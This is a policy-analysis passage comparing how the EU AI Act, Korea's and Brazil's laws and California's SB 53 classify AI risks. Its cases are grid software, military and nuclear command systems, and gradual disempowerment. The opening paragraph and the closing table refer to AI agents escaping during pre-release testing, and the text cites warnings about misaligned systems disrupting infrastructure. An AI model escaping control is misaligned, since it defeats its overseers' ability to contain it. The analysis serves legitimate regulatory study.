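Capability is the right basis for classification here, because the agents had no harmful purpose for anyone to declare. The failure was in timing, and OpenAI's framework has the same weakness because it requires safeguards during development only for models with Critical cyber ability. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. If the research model was also High, the framework allowed OpenAI to test it under reduced safeguards, as it did.

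### A small program in a power grid

In August 2003 an alarm program at an electricity company in Ohio stopped working, and the operators did not notice that their power lines were failing. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The program was ordinary software with no dangerous capabilities, but its failure mattered because of where the company had installed it.

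Suppose a network operator installs a small neural network that disconnects a power line before it overheats. If the model had 50 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion sensor readings (invented figures), training would take about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The EU's compute threshold is about three million times higher. The model cannot explain virology or attack a computer, so tests for dangerous capabilities would not flag it. SB 53 does not apply because the model is too small and because a simple malfunction is not one of the three kinds of conduct the law counts.

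The EU's list covers AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, whatever the size of the model. From December 2027 the provider will have to manage risks, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of the network, the provider must report it within two days. These duties are appropriate and fall on the right company, because the provider knows how the component works and can test it against the conditions on a real network.

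A recital in the Act describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. Software that forecasts demand and decides how much power each plant produces is necessary, so its provider could argue that it is not a safety component, even though a bad forecast could cause a blackout. The Act's broader general definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. This reading serves the law's purpose better, but until a court or the Commission settles the matter, each provider will choose which reading to follow.

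Korea lists energy supply among its high-impact fields, and the electricity network can clearly affect life and safety. But if officials continue to count only fully automated systems, the software may fall outside the class because an operator can overrule it. Brazil's test for software in a power network focuses on the consequences of a failure, so it handles the forecasting software better than the EU's recital does.

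Capability matters when an operator uses a general AI agent instead. Kierans and colleagues warn that a misaligned system with access to critical infrastructure could cause widespread disruption before anyone can intervene. The use-case tier would still apply to that agent, and the model rules would also require the developer to test it for hidden tendencies.

### Weapons and nuclear command

Classification by use should work best for military AI. For example, a program that helps commanders decide whether a radar signal is a missile could give the wrong answer when they have ten minutes to respond. Capability categories mostly miss this danger. They cover models that could help someone build a weapon or could escape control, and Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out harm from models that do important tasks badly. A regulator would have to look at where the program is used in the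 chain of command.

Yet the laws based on use mostly exclude such systems. The EU's law excludes exclusively military systems, and Korea's Act excludes AI used only for national defence or security, as specified by presidential decree. Both laws still cover products that also have civilian customers.

The EU's exclusion mentions systems but not models. If the radar program runs on a general-purpose model that also has civilian customers, the model's developer keeps its duties under Article 55. The developer must test for risks such as loss of control, but those duties don't require it to measure how often the model mistakes a flock of birds for a missile.

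SB 53 has no general military exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer need not count deaths from a lawful American strike. The exclusion doesn't cover use by a foreign army, which a developer would still have to consider if the model contributed in one of the three ways the law lists, such as by helping with a biological weapon.

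Brazil's ban on autonomous weapons, which appears to go furthest, does not cover weapons built specifically for the country's own army, because the bill exempts systems developed and used only for national defence. To stop the armed forces from using autonomous weapons, the senators would have had to make the ban apply despite this exemption. The ban could cover an armed drone for the police or private guards. It might also cover a farm drone that the army later arms, since nobody developed that drone solely for defence. It is also unclear whether the ban covers weapons that a Brazilian company builds for a foreign army, because the exemption is for national defence.

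Defenders of these exclusions point out that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and that a recital to the Act calls international law the better framework for rules on lethal force. They also argue that armed forces cannot show their systems to a civilian market regulator without revealing secrets. These arguments explain why product law is the wrong way to regulate military systems, but excluding the systems doesn't make them less dangerous. Governments have sometimes made rules about military uses in other ways. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, and not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Since 2012 a US Defense Department directive has required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The presidents' agreement included no inspections, and the US government can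 rewrite its directive. But both classify AI by use, so the civilian laws miss military systems because of their scope, not because they classify by use.

### Harm with no single cause

In the last case, many smaller harms add up to a catastrophe without an attacker or a faulty machine. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the "accumulative" route to existential catastrophe. She contrasts it with the "decisive" route, in which a very powerful system causes a sudden disaster, for instance by seizing control. On the accumulative route, manipulation reduces trust, automation upsets the economy, and insecure software makes infrastructure fragile. These harms interact and weaken society over time, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

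Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a different process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI can do these things more cheaply, companies and governments will depend less on the public and have less reason to respond to it. Those that keep people in charge at greater cost will then lose out to competitors. The changes reinforce one another, because those who gain economic power can use it to influence politics and culture. People as a whole could permanently lose their influence without anyone losing control of an AI system in the usual sense, since each system might still do what its owner wants.

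Both accounts are arguments about what could happen, and neither includes an estimate of how likely it is. Uuk and colleagues reviewed the academic literature and also concluded that systemic risks from AI rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually, but a literature review cannot show how likely such a process is.

Persuasion by AI could contribute to either process, and it is hard to classify in a list of uses. For example, a charity that raises money with a chatbot is doing something lawful and often good. The EU's entry on elections requires an intention to influence votes, and its ban on manipulation requires significant harm. Uuk and colleagues cite the possibility that many subtle political messages could together change an election without violating any individual's rights. A law that depends on identifying a high-risk use or an injured person may not cover such a case.

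A capability threshold can detect that one model has become unusually persuasive, and signatories of the EU code have to set one for harmful manipulation. But the threshold applies to each model separately, so it can miss their combined effect. Suppose a developer had to act if its assistant could shift support for a party by one percentage point, and ten companies each offered an assistant that shifted it by 0.3 points in the same direction. None would reach the threshold, but if the effects added up, support would move by three points, enough to decide many elections. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 points would catch all ten, but it would probably also catch newspapers' chatbots, health campaigns and anything else that explains a subject well.

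Defenders of classification by use can reply that a law can slow a process without addressing all of it. If Kasirzadeh is right that ordinary harms accumulate into a catastrophe, rules against biased recruitment, mass surveillance and unsafe infrastructure also reduce the risk of collapse. This reply is fairly convincing for her account but less so for gradual disempowerment, where many of the steps are not harms. For example, an accurate, fair and well-supervised tool that lets a tax office employ half as many people would meet every requirement in the EU Act.

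Those who prefer capability categories argue that tests of autonomy would give warning well before AI replaced people throughout the economy, because AI would first have to be able to do most of their work. The EU code also requires developers to look for risks beyond the four it names, and lists concentration of power as one example. But the safeguards that follow from a capability category are mostly filters, monitoring and protection against theft. These guard against criminals and escaped agents, but do not stop a lawful customer from replacing its staff with AI. The EU AI Act also requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced models, so a developer can set aside a process to which hundreds of ordinary models contribute.

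Some defenders would say that such changes are a matter for tax, labour, competition and election law, not AI classification. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial model. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on elections and public debate, a requirement based on reach rather than purpose or ability. But each assessment covers only one company. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence across society, for example by tracking how much of the economy's output comes from AI. A government could act on such figures through taxes or public ownership without classifying any system.

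Fry raises a more basic difficulty, arguing that some AI harms are not strictly risks because nobody can calculate their probability or severity. That is a fair description of gradual disempowerment at present. It is a reason not to put the process into a numbered tier, but it does not show that the process is unlikely. A society that waited for reliable probabilities might lose the means to respond before it got them.

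### The six cases compared

The table shows whether each scheme gives somebody a useful duty before the harm occurs. Specialised biological models have their own row because their result differs so much from a general chatbot's.

| Case | EU list of uses | EU model rules | Korea's two classes | Brazil's bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen, general chatbot | No | Yes, for developers above 10^25 FLOP or designated individually | High-performance class only, above 10^26 FLOP | Only if the developer foresees the danger | Yes, above 10^26 operations; fullest duties on large developers |
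| Pathogen, specialised biological model | No | No, unless the model counts as general-purpose | No | Unlikely | No |
| Major cyberattack | Protects some targets, does not restrict the attacker's model | Yes, whether or not a person directs the attack | High-performance class only | Only if the developer foresees the danger | Only for attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Agents escape before release | No | Disputed; stronger case if the model is already on sale | Unlikely | No | Duties on internal use apply; duty to report the incident doubtful |
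| AI failure in a power grid | Yes, for providers of safety components, from December 2027 | No, for a small model | High-impact class on paper, but officials read it narrowly | Yes, if physical safety or essential services are at risk | No |
| Weapons and nuclear command | Excluded if exclusively military | Only for models that also have civilian uses, and not for reliability in combat | Excluded if only for defence or security | Ban on autonomous weapons, but not for purpose-built defence systems | Partly; lawful federal activity does not count |
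| Harm that builds up | Individual harmful uses only | Partly, through the search for other risks | Individual harmful uses only | Broadest definition, but one system at a time | No |
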